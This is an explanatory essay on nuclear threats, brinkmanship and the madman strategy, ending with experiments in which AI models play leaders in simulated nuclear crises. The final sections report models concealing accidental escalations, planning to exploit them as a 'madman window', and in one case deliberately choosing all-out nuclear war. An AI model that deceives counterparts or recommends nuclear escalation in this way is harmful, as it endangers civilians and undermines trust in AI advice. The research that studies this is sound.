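Russia has repeatedly made nuclear threats since invading Ukraine in February 2022. Within days of the invasion, President Vladimir Putin ordered Russia's nuclear forces onto a special alert. In March 2023 he announced plans to station tactical nuclear warheads in Belarus. In November 2024 Washington allowed Ukraine to fire longer-range American missiles into Russia. Putin then approved a revised doctrine that widened the stated conditions for using nuclear weapons, but Ukraine fired the missiles anyway.

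The threats seem to have worked better as deterrence than as compellence. NATO countries stayed out of the fighting but kept arming Ukraine, and Russia refrained from attacking NATO territory. In their reply to the 2023 roundtable, Pauly and McDermott described this as an equilibrium that hurt both sides and offered several explanations. Russia might have done a poor job of leaving things to chance, cautious leaders might be better at brinkmanship than theorists had assumed, or luck might have played a large part.

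The first explanation fits the form of the threats. Speeches, deployments and changes of doctrine leave the decision to use nuclear weapons with Putin, so they mostly leave the enemy unsure what he will do, which Schelling thought a poor substitute for real risk. The war was a more convincing source of danger, because a stray missile or a clash with NATO forces could have widened it even if nobody intended it to spread.

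The American response also departed from Schelling's advice. Janice Gross Stein, another contributor to the roundtable by Hymans and colleagues, noted that Washington neither gave in nor made nuclear threats of its own. It warned that if Russia used a tactical nuclear weapon, the United States would respond severely but with conventional forces. Such a threat is easier to believe than a nuclear one because carrying it out would not immediately mean nuclear war. Russia had not used a nuclear weapon, but nobody outside the Kremlin can say whether the warning deterred Putin or whether he ever seriously considered using one.

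### What peaceful endings conceal

Every crisis between nuclear powers so far has ended without nuclear war, which makes it hard to tell a dangerous strategy from a safe one. Officials' estimates of the risk during the Cuban crisis ranged from one in a thousand to one in two. The peaceful outcome was only about twice as likely under the lowest estimate as under the highest, so it is weak evidence about which estimate was right.

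It is just as hard to tell who won and why. For years, anyone who classified the Cuban crisis without knowing about the deal over the missiles in Turkey would have recorded a clearer American victory than actually occurred. Preble and Ruiz go further and reject treating crises as data points at all, because each depended on particular people and circumstances that will not recur. Taken strictly, this argument would also rule out the lessons they draw from Kennedy's experience. A more modest conclusion is that a handful of crises can show that a mechanism is possible, but not how often it works.

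The most successful threats may leave no crisis to study, because a thoroughly deterred target never makes the challenge and so does not appear in a list of crises or compellent threats. Brookings' *Nuclear credibility in theory and in practice*, published in September 2026, examines whether different American nuclear strategies are associated with few or many nuclear crises. This comparison can detect successes that a count of winners and losers would miss. But governments choose their strategies partly in response to the dangers they face. A president who expects danger may adopt a more threatening strategy, and the crises that follow may result from the danger he expected rather than from the strategy.

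## Does it help to be irrational, or to seem so?

Schelling's shared risk can frighten even a target that is sure the threatener would never choose war. In the madman strategy, a leader instead cultivates a reputation for irrational or unpredictable behaviour so that others believe he might choose to carry out even a suicidal threat.

The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn popularised the phrase "rationality of irrationality" for the claim that it can be rational to be, or seem, disposed to act irrationally, because others then give way. In *On Escalation* (1965) he described how a skilful teenager might play chicken. He gets into the car drunk, throws whisky bottles out of the window so that everyone can see how drunk he is, and wears very dark glasses. Once the car is going fast, he throws out the steering wheel. Kahn added that the driver has a problem if his opponent isn't watching, or is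 doing the same thing.

### Losing control, meaning it and pretending

Kahn's driver combines several tricks that work differently. If he is really drunk, his control is impaired, so he may or may not swerve, and he can't tell in advance which. A sober driver could be just as dangerous if he sincerely preferred death to the shame of swerving. He would have a lasting disposition to carry out his threat, and he would do it on purpose. If the driver is only pretending to be drunk, he will swerve if he has to. Throwing away the steering wheel is an ordinary commitment that a sane driver could also make.

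| | What happens if the target defies | What the target has to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance device | The device settles the outcome at fixed odds | That the threatener cannot switch it off |
| Real loss of control | The threatener may lash out, at odds nobody knows | That his judgement may fail |
| Lasting disposition | The threatener carries out the threat on purpose | That he really has this disposition |
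| Pretence | The threatener backs down | That he is not pretending |

The owner of Schelling's black box stays rational and leaves only the outcome to chance. He picks the odds, notices when the target has complied and can negotiate sensibly about what happens next. If a leader has lost control of himself, nobody knows how likely he is to carry out his threat. He may also misjudge other things, including whether the target has done what he asked.

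A leader with a lasting disposition to carry out his threats adds no randomness, because he would do it every time. The only uncertainty is the target's, about what kind of leader it faces. Pretending to have this disposition does the least harm when the threat fails, because the pretender backs down, but any sane leader might try it for that reason.

### Ellsberg's blackmailer

Daniel Ellsberg set out the logic in "The Political Uses of Madness", a public lecture he gave in Boston on 26 March 1959, three years before the Cuban crisis. McManus (2019), in *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, considers the lecture the first and most complete statement of the theory. Ellsberg argued that a blackmailer who threatens a war that would be terrible for both sides is more likely to get what he demands if he is "convincingly mad".

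The victim does not have to be sure of this. Let p be the probability that it assigns to war if it defies. In the threat game, it gains 1 by defying safely and loses 100 in a war, so it gives way if p is above 1/101, or about 1 per cent. The smallest effective fractional threat has the same condition, except that p now describes the victim's opinion of the blackmailer. If the blackmailer seems slightly unhinged, p may easily exceed this threshold, though it may not if he seems entirely sane. Ellsberg imagined a victim who thinks that "this blackmailer is at least 1% likely to do anything".

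Unpredictability of this kind is much less useful against a victim that cares more about the issue. If defying safely were worth 25 instead of 1, the victim would hold out until p reached 20 per cent, and a vague reputation for wildness might not raise p that high. Ellsberg therefore described a different sort of madman, who is consistent and predictable but wants strange things. He may be indifferent to the costs of war, or unwilling to accept anything short of total victory. A victim that believes this is almost certain that refusing will lead to war. Ellsberg thought Hitler had relied on unpredictability when he sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, and on his abnormal goals when he demanded the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia, in 1938.

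Two weeks before the Boston lecture, Ellsberg gave another, which RAND later reprinted as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968). It describes four ways to make a threat plausible when carrying it out would hurt the blackmailer, and appearing irrational is only one of them. He can also bind himself irrevocably, put up something he will forfeit if he backs down, or make the victim unsure what would be rational for the blackmailer. Ellsberg didn't recommend madness to his own government, and he told McManus that he had meant the theory as a warning about how America's adversaries might behave.

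Schelling made similar remarks in *The Strategy of Conflict*, where he wrote that many attributes of rationality are "strategic disabilities" in some conflicts, and in *Arms and Influence*, where he gave the example of mental patients who get their way by threatening to harm themselves. McManus points out that Schelling never defined madness or distinguished one kind from another.

Ellsberg's arithmetic also implies that pretending to be mad works less well as more leaders do it. Suppose one in 20 of the leaders who behave wildly really is mad. A victim whose threshold for giving way is about a 1 per cent chance of real madness should give way to all of them, which gives sane leaders a reason to behave wildly too. Once there are 200 pretenders for every real madman, the chance of meeting a real one is about 0.5 per cent, and the victim should defy them all. Pretending works better if the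 pretender can do something that other sane people would find hard to imitate.

### Parfit's armed robber

The best-known philosophical example avoids that problem by using a drug. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit called it "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery". A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to shoot his children one by one unless he hands over the gold in his safe within five minutes. The police are fifteen minutes away. Refusing would put the children at risk, but handing over the gold wouldn't make the family safe either, because the robber might kill them to stop them from describing his car to the police.

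The man swallows a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He reels around the room and asks the robber to kill his children because he loves them. When the robber tortures him, he says that it is agony and asks the robber to continue. Since no threat can now make the man open the safe, the robber can only run away. The robber also has less reason to kill a witness who seems unable to write down a number plate.

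Parfit concluded that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. The man is sane when he takes the drug, and taking it is his best option. But what he does afterwards, such as begging someone to kill his children, is still irrational.

The philosopher David Gauthier argued against that separation. He claimed that if adopting a policy of retaliation is rational because it will probably deter an attack, then carrying it out is rational too, even after deterrence has failed. Parfit answered with an example of two people on a desert island, each able to see the other's dispositions. One has become someone who always carries out his threats, and he makes the other work for him by threatening to set off a bomb that could destroy the island. It would be rational for the worker to become someone who always ignores threats, because the bomber would then gain nothing by threatening him. But if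 the bomber threatened him anyway and he knowingly ignored the threat, he would get himself killed and gain nothing. Parfit thought it absurd to call this rational, and most readers will probably agree. The dispute matters less to the target, which only needs to know whether the threatener would retaliate.

The robbery case gives little support to a government that wants to use madness as a threat, because the father uses it to resist a threat. The robber watches the drug take effect, so he has no reason to suspect an act, and the effect soon wears off. Parfit also noted that the father has no gun, so the risk that he will hurt his family while he is irrational is small. A president in the same state would still have his nuclear weapons. A father who only pretended to be mad might give himself away as soon as the robber aimed at a child.

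### Nixon's secret alert

Richard Nixon tried to seem irrational. His chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, recalled in a 1978 memoir that Nixon called this his "Madman Theory" and wanted the North Vietnamese to believe he might do anything to end the war. Aides were to let slip that he was obsessed with communism, that they couldn't restrain him when he was angry, and that he had his hand on the nuclear button. Nixon predicted that the North Vietnamese leader, Ho Chi Minh, would be begging for peace within two days. Ellsberg did not believe Nixon had got the idea from him.

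By July 1969 the Navy had drawn up a plan, code-named Duck Hook, to mine North Vietnam's main harbour. The National Security Archive's *The Movement and the "Madman"* (2023) describes how the anti-war movement, which had called national protests for October and November, led Nixon to put off escalating the war. Instead, he approved a worldwide alert of American nuclear forces. In late October, eighteen B-52 bombers carrying nuclear weapons flew patrols for three days. His government hid the alert from the American public but wanted Soviet intelligence to notice it, apparently so that Moscow would press North Vietnam to make concessions.

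The concessions did not come, and American troops went on fighting in Vietnam until 1973. Scott Sagan and the historian Jeremi Suri judged the alert ineffective and dangerous. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, seems not to have understood what Nixon was trying to tell him. Even historians with access to American files still disagree about the alert's purpose, and one alternative explanation is that Nixon wanted to deter a Soviet nuclear strike on China. Soviet officers watching bombers therefore had little chance of connecting the alert with Vietnam.

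But the danger was real, as the Greenland bomber crash had shown the year before. Nixon therefore ran some of the risks of brinkmanship without meeting Schelling's condition that the other side recognise the risk and know how to end it.

Samuel Seitz, a political scientist interviewed for the MIT Center for International Studies' *Do madman tactics work?*, blames the failure of madman tactics on problems of signalling, credibility and reassurance. Nixon's alert failed at signalling, so it provides little evidence about what happens when an opponent does believe that a leader is mad.

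### Why give in to a madman?

An opponent who is convinced that the threatener is mad may still refuse to give in. A threat must come with an assurance that giving in will prevent the attack, and this is hard to believe from a madman, whose promises are no more trustworthy than his self-restraint. If the madman might attack anyway, the opponent gains very little by giving in.

Let q be the probability of war if the target complies, and keep the other payoffs as before. The target now gives way only if

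```
101p − 100q > 1
```

Suppose a leader is calm unless provoked, with p at 2 per cent and q at zero. The left side is 2.02, so the target complies. For a much more frightening leader, with p at 20 per cent and q at 19.5 per cent, the left side is only 0.7, so the target defies him. Leverage depends on the gap between the two risks, but a general reputation for violence raises both.

A madman who always wants more also gives his target a reason to resist, even if he keeps his word each time. If the target expects ten demands of the same size, and thinks that standing firm once would end them, it weighs a loss of 100 in war against 10 units of concessions instead of 1. It will then hold out against a risk of war of up to about 9 per cent. It may also prefer to fight now, before its concessions make the madman stronger. McManus and the political scientist Andrew Kydd reached a similar result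 in a 2017 model, in which a state that would lose little in a war makes more believable threats but can find it harder to win concessions peacefully.

Defenders of the strategy can reply that a leader need not seem mad about everything. This is McManus's own answer in *Revisiting the Madman Theory*. She sorts perceived madness by whether the leader pursues extreme goals rationally or fails to weigh consequences at all, and by whether this is confined to a particular issue or provocation. She then examines one leader of each kind:

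| | Extreme goals, rationally pursued | Failure to weigh consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Confined to one issue or provocation | Helpful: Hitler over the Sudetenland, 1938 | Potentially helpful: Khrushchev over Berlin, 1958–59 |
| Present in everything the leader does | Harmful: Saddam Hussein before the 2003 invasion | Harmful: Muammar al-Qaddafi in the 1980s |

The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, privately called Hitler "half mad" in September 1938. He was certain that refusing Hitler the Sudetenland would mean war, and Hitler assured him that it was his last territorial ambition in Europe. Chamberlain believed this, or at least hoped it was true, and gave way. After Hitler occupied Prague six months later, the same reassurance could not work again, and Britain promised to defend Poland.

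In 1956 Dulles told colleagues that the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was often drunk, reacted emotionally and might act without thinking of the consequences. When Khrushchev threatened Western access to Berlin two years later, British officials feared a wild reaction and wanted to accommodate him. President Eisenhower refused because he thought backing down would gravely damage America's position. Ellsberg's arithmetic roughly predicts this difference, since a modest chance of irrational war makes only the opponent with less at stake back down. Some American officials had also begun to suspect Khrushchev's outbursts were an act.

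Saddam's problem was that he could not reassure his opponents. British intelligence analysts thought he was rational but liked taking risks and had a distorted view of costs and benefits. But President George W. Bush called him a madman and doubted that anyone could contain him. Saddam readmitted weapons inspectors in late 2002, but this did not prevent the invasion. Reagan administration officials thought Qaddafi might lash out at any time, whatever they did. When they bombed Libya in 1986, their targets included the compound where he lived, and McManus thinks they probably hoped to kill him.

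These cases make the theory plausible but can't prove it, as McManus acknowledges. Saddam and Qaddafi led much weaker countries than the United States, and might have fared badly whether or not others thought they were irrational. Hitler faced governments that were desperate to avoid another war.

### What the numbers show

McManus also tested the strategy statistically in *Crazy Like a Fox?* (McManus, 2020), which she published in December 2019 and corrected in 2020. She measured each leader's reputation by searching news articles for words associated with madness (the *Online Appendix* describes the procedure) and adjusting for how much coverage the leader would normally receive. In one test, she used 62,384 observations of pairs of leaders to examine whether one started a militarised dispute with the other by threatening, displaying or using force. In another, she examined whether the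 targets of 759 such disputes responded with military action.

Her statistical model gives its results as coefficients, which can be turned into rough probabilities for an otherwise average case:

| Leader's reputation for madness | Chance that a given other leader starts a dispute with him | Chance that the target resists militarily if he starts one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 42% |
| Slight | 1.1% | 35% |
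| Strong | 6.0% | 59% |

The middle column is evidence against the madman strategy as a deterrent. Other leaders were much more likely to challenge someone with a strong reputation for madness, and this held in every variation McManus tried. But the reputation may not have caused the challenges. Governments and newspapers tend to call an enemy mad when they are already heading for a confrontation with him. McManus used the previous year's reputation, and the result held when she removed quotations or used only non-American sources. Still, a hostile relationship can last for years and produce both the insults and the disputes. Saddam also appears in 12 of the 20 observations that influenced the result most.

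The evidence on what happens once a dispute has begun is weaker. Only about 14 of the 759 disputes had an initiator with a strong reputation for madness. When McManus used a continuous measure of reputation and left out the six most extreme observations, the harmful effect shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant. It disappeared when she averaged reputations over five years. The apparent benefit of a slight reputation for madness, 35 per cent against 42, is small enough to be due to chance.

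A slight reputation for irrationality did seem to help leaders whose country held less than about 40 per cent of the two sides' combined military power. McManus substantially changed this part of the article in a correction, because the original had miscoded relative military strength. She argues that a weak country's leader is less able to exploit a concession later, so his opponent has less to fear from giving way. If she is right, an American president is badly placed to use the strategy.

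When someone else started the dispute, leaders with a strong reputation for madness in newspapers were less likely than others to respond with force (about 22 per cent compared with 42 per cent). They were apparently able to show restraint, so their reputations may not be a reliable guide to their behaviour.

### The cost at home

In *Madman or Mad Genius?*, Schwartz (2023) ran five survey experiments, randomly varying what respondents read and comparing their answers. He found that perceived madness brings limited advantages in bargaining with foreign adversaries, which he considers clearer support for the theory than most earlier research had found. But it also brought significant disadvantages at home, which he thinks could cancel out part of the gain.

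Random assignment avoids the main weakness of McManus's statistics, because a history of hostility cannot explain the difference between respondents who read about a madman and those who did not. But answering a survey about a crisis is very different from handling one. The two studies also measure different things. A survey can show that madness makes a particular threat more believable, while McManus's dispute data include the reputation's other effects, such as other governments deciding that the leader is a menace.

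The political damage at home also matters abroad, because foreign governments can see it. *Nuclear Deterrence Needs to Account for Domestic Politics* (Sukin and Seitz, 2026) reports an experiment in which public opinion affected how credible a nuclear signal seemed, particularly when it came from a democracy. Respondents also gave considerable weight to the leader's psychology and ideology. A president who alarms his own voters may therefore look both dangerous and constrained. Nixon is a partial example. Protests helped stop him from escalating, but the protesters objected to the war rather than to his state of mind.

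### Trump's unpredictability

Donald Trump has openly praised unpredictability. In 2016 he told the *New York Times* that he did not want other countries to know what he was thinking. In 2018 he joked that the risk of dealing with a madman was Kim Jong-un's problem, not his. Such remarks can undermine the strategy, because a leader who explains that his wildness is useful gives his opponents a reason to think it is an act.

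His second term has revived the debate. Latham (2026) describes tariffs and military threats that appear and then vanish, and a White House that seems to regard erratic behaviour as an asset. Ellsberg's blackmailer was unpredictable only in ways that made him more dangerous than a sane man, but an erratic leader may also do less than he threatened. If he often withdraws his threats, his targets have good reason to wait. McManus similarly argues in Good Authority that erratic leaders' threats can be less credible than those of someone who conveys calm certainty.

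Unpredictability can also weaken promises to allies. Sukin and Seitz argue that Trump has undermined the American nuclear guarantee by repeatedly questioning whether commitments to allies will last. An adversary that cannot predict him may fear that he will overreact to an attack on an ally, or hope that he will not react at all.

Most recent scholars who discuss Trump return to the problem of reassurance. In a 2025 lecture also called *Crazy Like a Fox?*, McManus argued that perceived madness makes threats more credible but makes it harder to commit credibly to peace, especially when the reputation for madness is very strong. Responsible Statecraft's *The hidden costs of Trump's 'madman' approach to tariffs* says his trade threats may have a strategic logic but will probably fail.

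The war with Iran in 2026 raised the same issue with far more at stake. In April, Trump warned that a whole civilisation would die that night if Iran did not make a deal, which some observers took as an implicit nuclear threat. In comments published by the Institute for Public Accuracy that spring, the sociologist Thomas Reifer said Iran was unlikely to accept Trump's terms, or even negotiate, if it believed from past experience that talks were a pretext for further attacks. He gave this opinion during the war, without access to Iranian deliberations. But if he was right, a more terrifying threat would not have helped, because Iran already believed Trump would attack and doubted he would stop even if it negotiated.

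## What have experiments with automated launch systems and AI models shown?

A leader who uses the madman strategy has to convince others that he might really be mad. If he handed the launch decision to a machine, his state of mind would no longer matter once the machine was on. Pauly and McDermott argued that someone must still choose nuclear war, but they made an exception for such machines. There is no record of a government using one to back a demand, so the evidence comes from surveys in which people imagine facing an automated threat and from simulations in which AI models play the leaders.

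### The Soviet "Dead Hand"

The closest real system was the Soviet Union's Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, which *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes briefly. Once someone switched it on, its sensors monitored radiation, ground tremors and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If they detected one, the system checked whether it still had a link to the Soviet leadership. If the link was down, the system treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

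Perimeter was only partly automatic, because the official still had to decide. It also solved a different problem from the one in the threat game. Few people doubted that the Soviet Union would want to retaliate for a nuclear attack on its own territory, but such an attack might leave nobody able to give the order. Perimeter did not make threats over smaller matters, such as a piece of an ally's land, more believable.

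A fully automatic system that launches whenever an enemy crosses a line threatens certain punishment, so π is close to 1 in Schelling's model of fractional threats. Chance enters only if the system malfunctions, and the risk of an accident depends on the sensors and the software. Schelling's black box, by contrast, carries a small risk every day.

### A threat over Estonia

Schwartz and Horowitz ran three survey experiments in Britain to test whether automation makes a nuclear threat more credible to the people it is aimed at. They registered their predictions before collecting the data. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the scenario, President Putin at first warned NATO not to attack Russian forces there with missiles or strike aircraft, but did not mention nuclear weapons.

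Respondents then read a version in which Putin threatened to respond immediately with at least one nuclear weapon against targets in Britain and other European countries. In the human-controlled form, Putin kept the decision to launch. In the automated form, Russia's AI systems would launch by themselves if its early-warning systems detected the missiles or aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that Putin had given the order and, in the automated form, that the system was on.

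The first experiment, in September 2023, used 800 members of the public, about 400 for each form of the threat. The second, in February 2024, used about 1,060. Its wording left out a sentence saying that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision, because a real system might have an override. The third, in October 2024, used the same milder wording with 117 members of parliament (MPs). Each MP read both forms of the threat, in random order.

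An explicit nuclear threat of either kind had more effect than the vague warning. In the first experiment, the share of respondents who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line rose from 35 to 56 per cent, and support for crossing it fell from 54 to 45 per cent. But explicit threats also made people keener to increase defence spending and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons, which would presumably work against Russia later.

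Automation added less, and not consistently:

| Effect of automating an explicit threat | First public sample | Second public sample | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use seems likelier if NATO crosses the line | Yes, by about 12 percentage points | Yes | No clear effect (0.6 points) |
| Respondents are more opposed to crossing it | Yes | No clear effect | Yes, slightly |
| An accidental launch seems likelier | Yes, by about 13 points | Yes | No clear effect (1.6 points) |

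In the first sample, 20 per cent of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 11 per cent of those who read about the human-controlled one. Automating the threat lowered MPs' support for crossing the line by about 9 percentage points, but it did not make them think nuclear use was more likely. They put the chance at about 39 per cent for both threats, compared with 34 per cent after the vague warning.

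Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for an unfamiliar machine that nobody can bargain with, or they may have thought it easier to justify backing down to voters if they could point to something unprecedented. The second explanation has little to do with credibility, since it would hold even if the MPs privately thought the machine no more dangerous than Putin. The effect may also be partly due to chance, since it was only 0.18 points on the full seven-point scale, in a sample of 117.

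The MPs' percentages are hard to take literally. After the vague warning, they put the chance of nuclear use at 34 per cent and still leaned, on average, towards crossing the line. Anyone who knowingly accepted that risk would have to value defending Estonia more than half as much as avoiding a nuclear strike. Some MPs may care that much, or those who wanted to fight may have been the ones who thought a strike unlikely. But people answering a survey may also not treat such numbers as odds they would bet on.

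The MPs also doubted that the machine would do what Putin had announced. If it worked, it would launch every time NATO crossed the line, so they should have put the chance of nuclear use near 100 per cent, but they put it at 39. They may have suspected an override or a bluff. Their doubt is a problem for anyone hoping to gain credibility by automating a threat, especially as they had been told that their own side's intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system existed and was switched on. That would be the hardest thing to establish in a real crisis, and Schwartz and Horowitz accept that uncertainty about it could make such threats less effective.

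### Fear of accidents can weaken the threat

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the public's fear of accidents might help a government that automates its threats, because brinkmanship works by making the target feel in danger. But they asked about the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons by mistake even if NATO did not cross the line. A risk that remains even if the target complies weakens a threat, because leverage depends on how much riskier it is to defy than to comply. The same problem weakens the threats of a madman who might attack anyway.

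In the first public sample, automation raised the perceived risk of defying Russia by about 12 points and the perceived risk of complying by about 13, so the gap between them did not widen. Among MPs, the gap was about 12 points with Putin in control and about 11 with the machine in control. On these figures, automation should have given Russia no extra leverage, yet opposition to crossing the line still rose clearly in two of the three samples. Respondents may not have compared the two risks, or they may have assumed that Russia would switch the machine off once NATO had backed down.

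Governments have so far mostly promised not to build such systems. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But AI models could influence the advice those humans receive, so several researchers have tested how the models behave in a nuclear crisis.

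### Twenty-one simulated crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash in a simulated nuclear crisis. In each game, two players led rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intended action and privately chose its actual one, which could be different. Neither model saw the other's choice until both had decided. They chose from 30 actions, from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game outright. Nine games could run for up to 40 turns, while the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20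 turns.

Payne also added accidents to the game. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, even just announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, an accident could replace that action with one that was one to three steps higher. The chance of this was 5, 10 or 15 per cent, depending on whether the assessed risk of miscalculation was low, medium or high. The affected model received notice that the escalation was an accident, but its opponent saw only the more extreme action.

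This rule resembles Schelling's series of wires in that every nuclear step carried some risk of going further than the model had chosen. The step just below all-out war was a "Final Nuclear Warning". Any accident there would start the war, so a model that issued the warning ran a 5 to 15 per cent risk of doing so. For Schelling, such a risk works as a threat only if the target recognises the danger, but Payne's rule hid from each side that the other's action had been an accident. Payne doesn't say whether the models were given the odds in advance.

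### Accidents that nobody admitted

Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, on 46 turns in all. The game prompted the affected model to consider telling its opponent that the escalation was unintended, but none ever did.

Some models reasoned that the misunderstanding could help them. GPT-5.2 wrote in its private reasoning that an accident "provides a 'madman' window", because its opponent might now think it willing to escalate unpredictably. Gemini planned to use the same impression to secure the territory it had gained. Claude noted that an accident could provide cover for nuclear posturing it was already planning. In another game, however, it expressed concern that an accident had revealed its reluctance to escalate deliberately.

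This is closer to the madman strategy than to brinkmanship. The models' strategy relied on a chance event being mistaken for evidence of a reckless character. A leader who wanted to exploit shared risk would instead make it known that the event was an accident, because that would show that events could slip out of his control. In Payne's games, opponents took accidents for deliberate aggression, which gave them a reason to escalate in return.

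The models' private reasoning is also limited evidence of why they acted, because a model can write down a plausible reason that had little to do with its choice. Payne tried to limit this problem by making the models write their assessments before they chose, but GPT-5.2 often wrote that its position was getting worse and then did little about it. He reports that models sometimes exploited accidents, so the quotations show that the idea appeared in their reasoning, not that it regularly guided their play.

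Gemini described unpredictability as a strategy on 29 per cent of turns and Claude on 14 per cent, while GPT-5.2 never did. Part of this came from Payne's instructions, which described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, with an "intuitive with bravado" decision style. Gemini repeated that phrase when it explained its tactics. The instructions can't account for the whole difference between the models, because GPT-5.2 also played that leader.

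Being unpredictable did not obviously help Gemini. It did roughly what it had announced only half the time, compared with more than 70 per cent of the time for GPT-5.2 and Claude, and opponents rated it not credible more than twice as often as the other two. Gemini won 4 of its 12 games against other models, while GPT-5.2 won 6 and Claude won 8. With so few games, luck could explain much of the difference in wins.

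### How GPT-5.2 reached all-out war

GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline. It lost all four that it played against other models, and Payne found that its opponents had learned they could safely escalate against it. With a deadline, it won six games out of eight and went at least as far as a tactical nuclear strike in every one. Payne suspects that training had made it restrained except when it otherwise faced certain defeat, but he had no access to the details of that training.

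GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because of the accident rule. In one game it had chosen the Final Nuclear Warning. In the other it had chosen an "Expanded Nuclear Campaign" of several tactical strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". That option was three steps below the top, so only the largest possible accident could have taken it to all-out war. Payne wrongly writes in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, but he makes clear in the main text that it did not.

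Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately. It did so on the fourth turn of a game whose instructions stated that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated faced total annihilation.

GPT-5.2's two simulated wars illustrate Schelling's curved slope well, but they are not evidence of how often such slips would happen with real weapons, because Payne set the odds himself.

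### Why the nuclear threats seldom worked

Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions after which he could observe the opponent's next move. The opponent de-escalated in only 25 per cent of cases. After tactical nuclear strikes and anything more extreme, the rate was 18 per cent according to his main text, but 14 per cent (4 of 28 cases) according to a table in his appendix. Explicit conditional threats ("if you do this, I will do that") succeeded about as often as nuclear actions in general, in 77 of 285 cases.

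Even these successes were modest, because an opponent that "de-escalated" had become less violent without giving in. Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, from symbolic gestures to surrender, and no model ever chose one.

The 25 per cent figure alone does not show that nuclear threats fail to work on AI models, because it would have to be compared with how often opponents de-escalated after conventional actions. The scoring also gave the models little incentive to back down. A side that launched an all-out nuclear attack gained territory, and could win the game if its opponent had not launched one on the same turn. Giving way while the other side escalated meant losing territory.

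Although carrying out the threat is ruinous in the threat game, it could be the winning move in Payne's game. The simulation therefore left out much of the problem Schelling was trying to solve, and a model that escalated to the end may simply have been trying to win under the game's rules. The models also faced no real harm. Fear helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev, and Payne suggests that its absence may explain why the models treated tactical nuclear weapons as an ordinary option.

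None of the 30 actions let a model threaten a strike with a stated probability and bind itself to the result. The games included talk about unpredictability and attempts to profit from accidents, but they cannot show whether a model would use a random device to make a threat believable. Newer models have since superseded the three that Payne tested, as he expected.

### One model, very different behaviour

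Two studies from August 2026 suggest how much such results depend on the set-up. Jensen and colleagues asked eight models multiple-choice questions about 151 scenarios written by experts, about half of which concerned escalation in a crisis. Each question made a real country the decision-maker. The models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) presented nine models with the last round of a board game between two invented countries, only one of which had nuclear weapons. The models advised the nuclear-armed country, whose leaders expected to win. Launching would win the game immediately, and the other country could not retaliate.

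All three researchers or teams tested GPT-5.2:

| Study | What GPT-5.2 was doing | How often it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Leading a nuclear power against another | In 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | The same | In every game |
| Jensen and colleagues | Answering one question about a real country's crisis | In under 2% of answers about escalation |
| Touchent | Choosing the last move against a defenceless opponent | In 93–100% of runs, depending on the scenario and language |

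Some of the gap comes from what the researchers counted. King's College London, where Payne works, announced that the models had threatened nuclear strikes in 95 per cent of the simulations, and his paper gives the same figure for games with tactical nuclear use. But a single strike puts a whole game in that category. The models chose a tactical strike or something more severe in at least 28 of roughly 650 individual choices, or about 4 per cent.

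The rest of the gap is probably due to differences between the situations. Touchent's prompt never mentioned civilians or any downside to launching, so a model pursuing only the stated goal had no reason not to launch. Jensen and colleagues did not tell their models to win anything. Their models threatened to use nuclear weapons in between 8 and 22 per cent of answers about escalation, much more often than they used them. Such results are weak evidence of what a model would do in a crisis with different incentives.

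Researchers have not settled what drives the escalation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran another wargame in which AI players led two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. Their answer, given in the paper's full title, is "We Don't Know". Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no wargame using language models should inform military planning or policy without a safety case that outsiders can audit, meaning a documented argument that the system is safe for that use. He thinks open-ended wargames are currently better suited to exposing the models' failures. He worries, among other things, that a model may decide both what a player attempts and what happens as a result. Payne avoided this by using fixed rules to determine the outcome, though the rules also shaped the results.

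### Inconsistent answers as a source of chance

An AI adviser could also add to the risk in a crisis without anyone intending it. Jensen and colleagues had each model answer each question about escalation five times, and all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of these questions, a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. The proportion ranged from 13 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 42 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2. Some variation was to be expected, because the researchers used a setting that lets chance influence the wording of each answer and shuffled the order of the options each time.

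Small changes to the question also affected the answers. On average, the models chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. The gap may partly reflect real differences between the two countries' strategies. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike raised DeepSeek's rate by 8 percentage points, but made no clear difference for five of the eight models.

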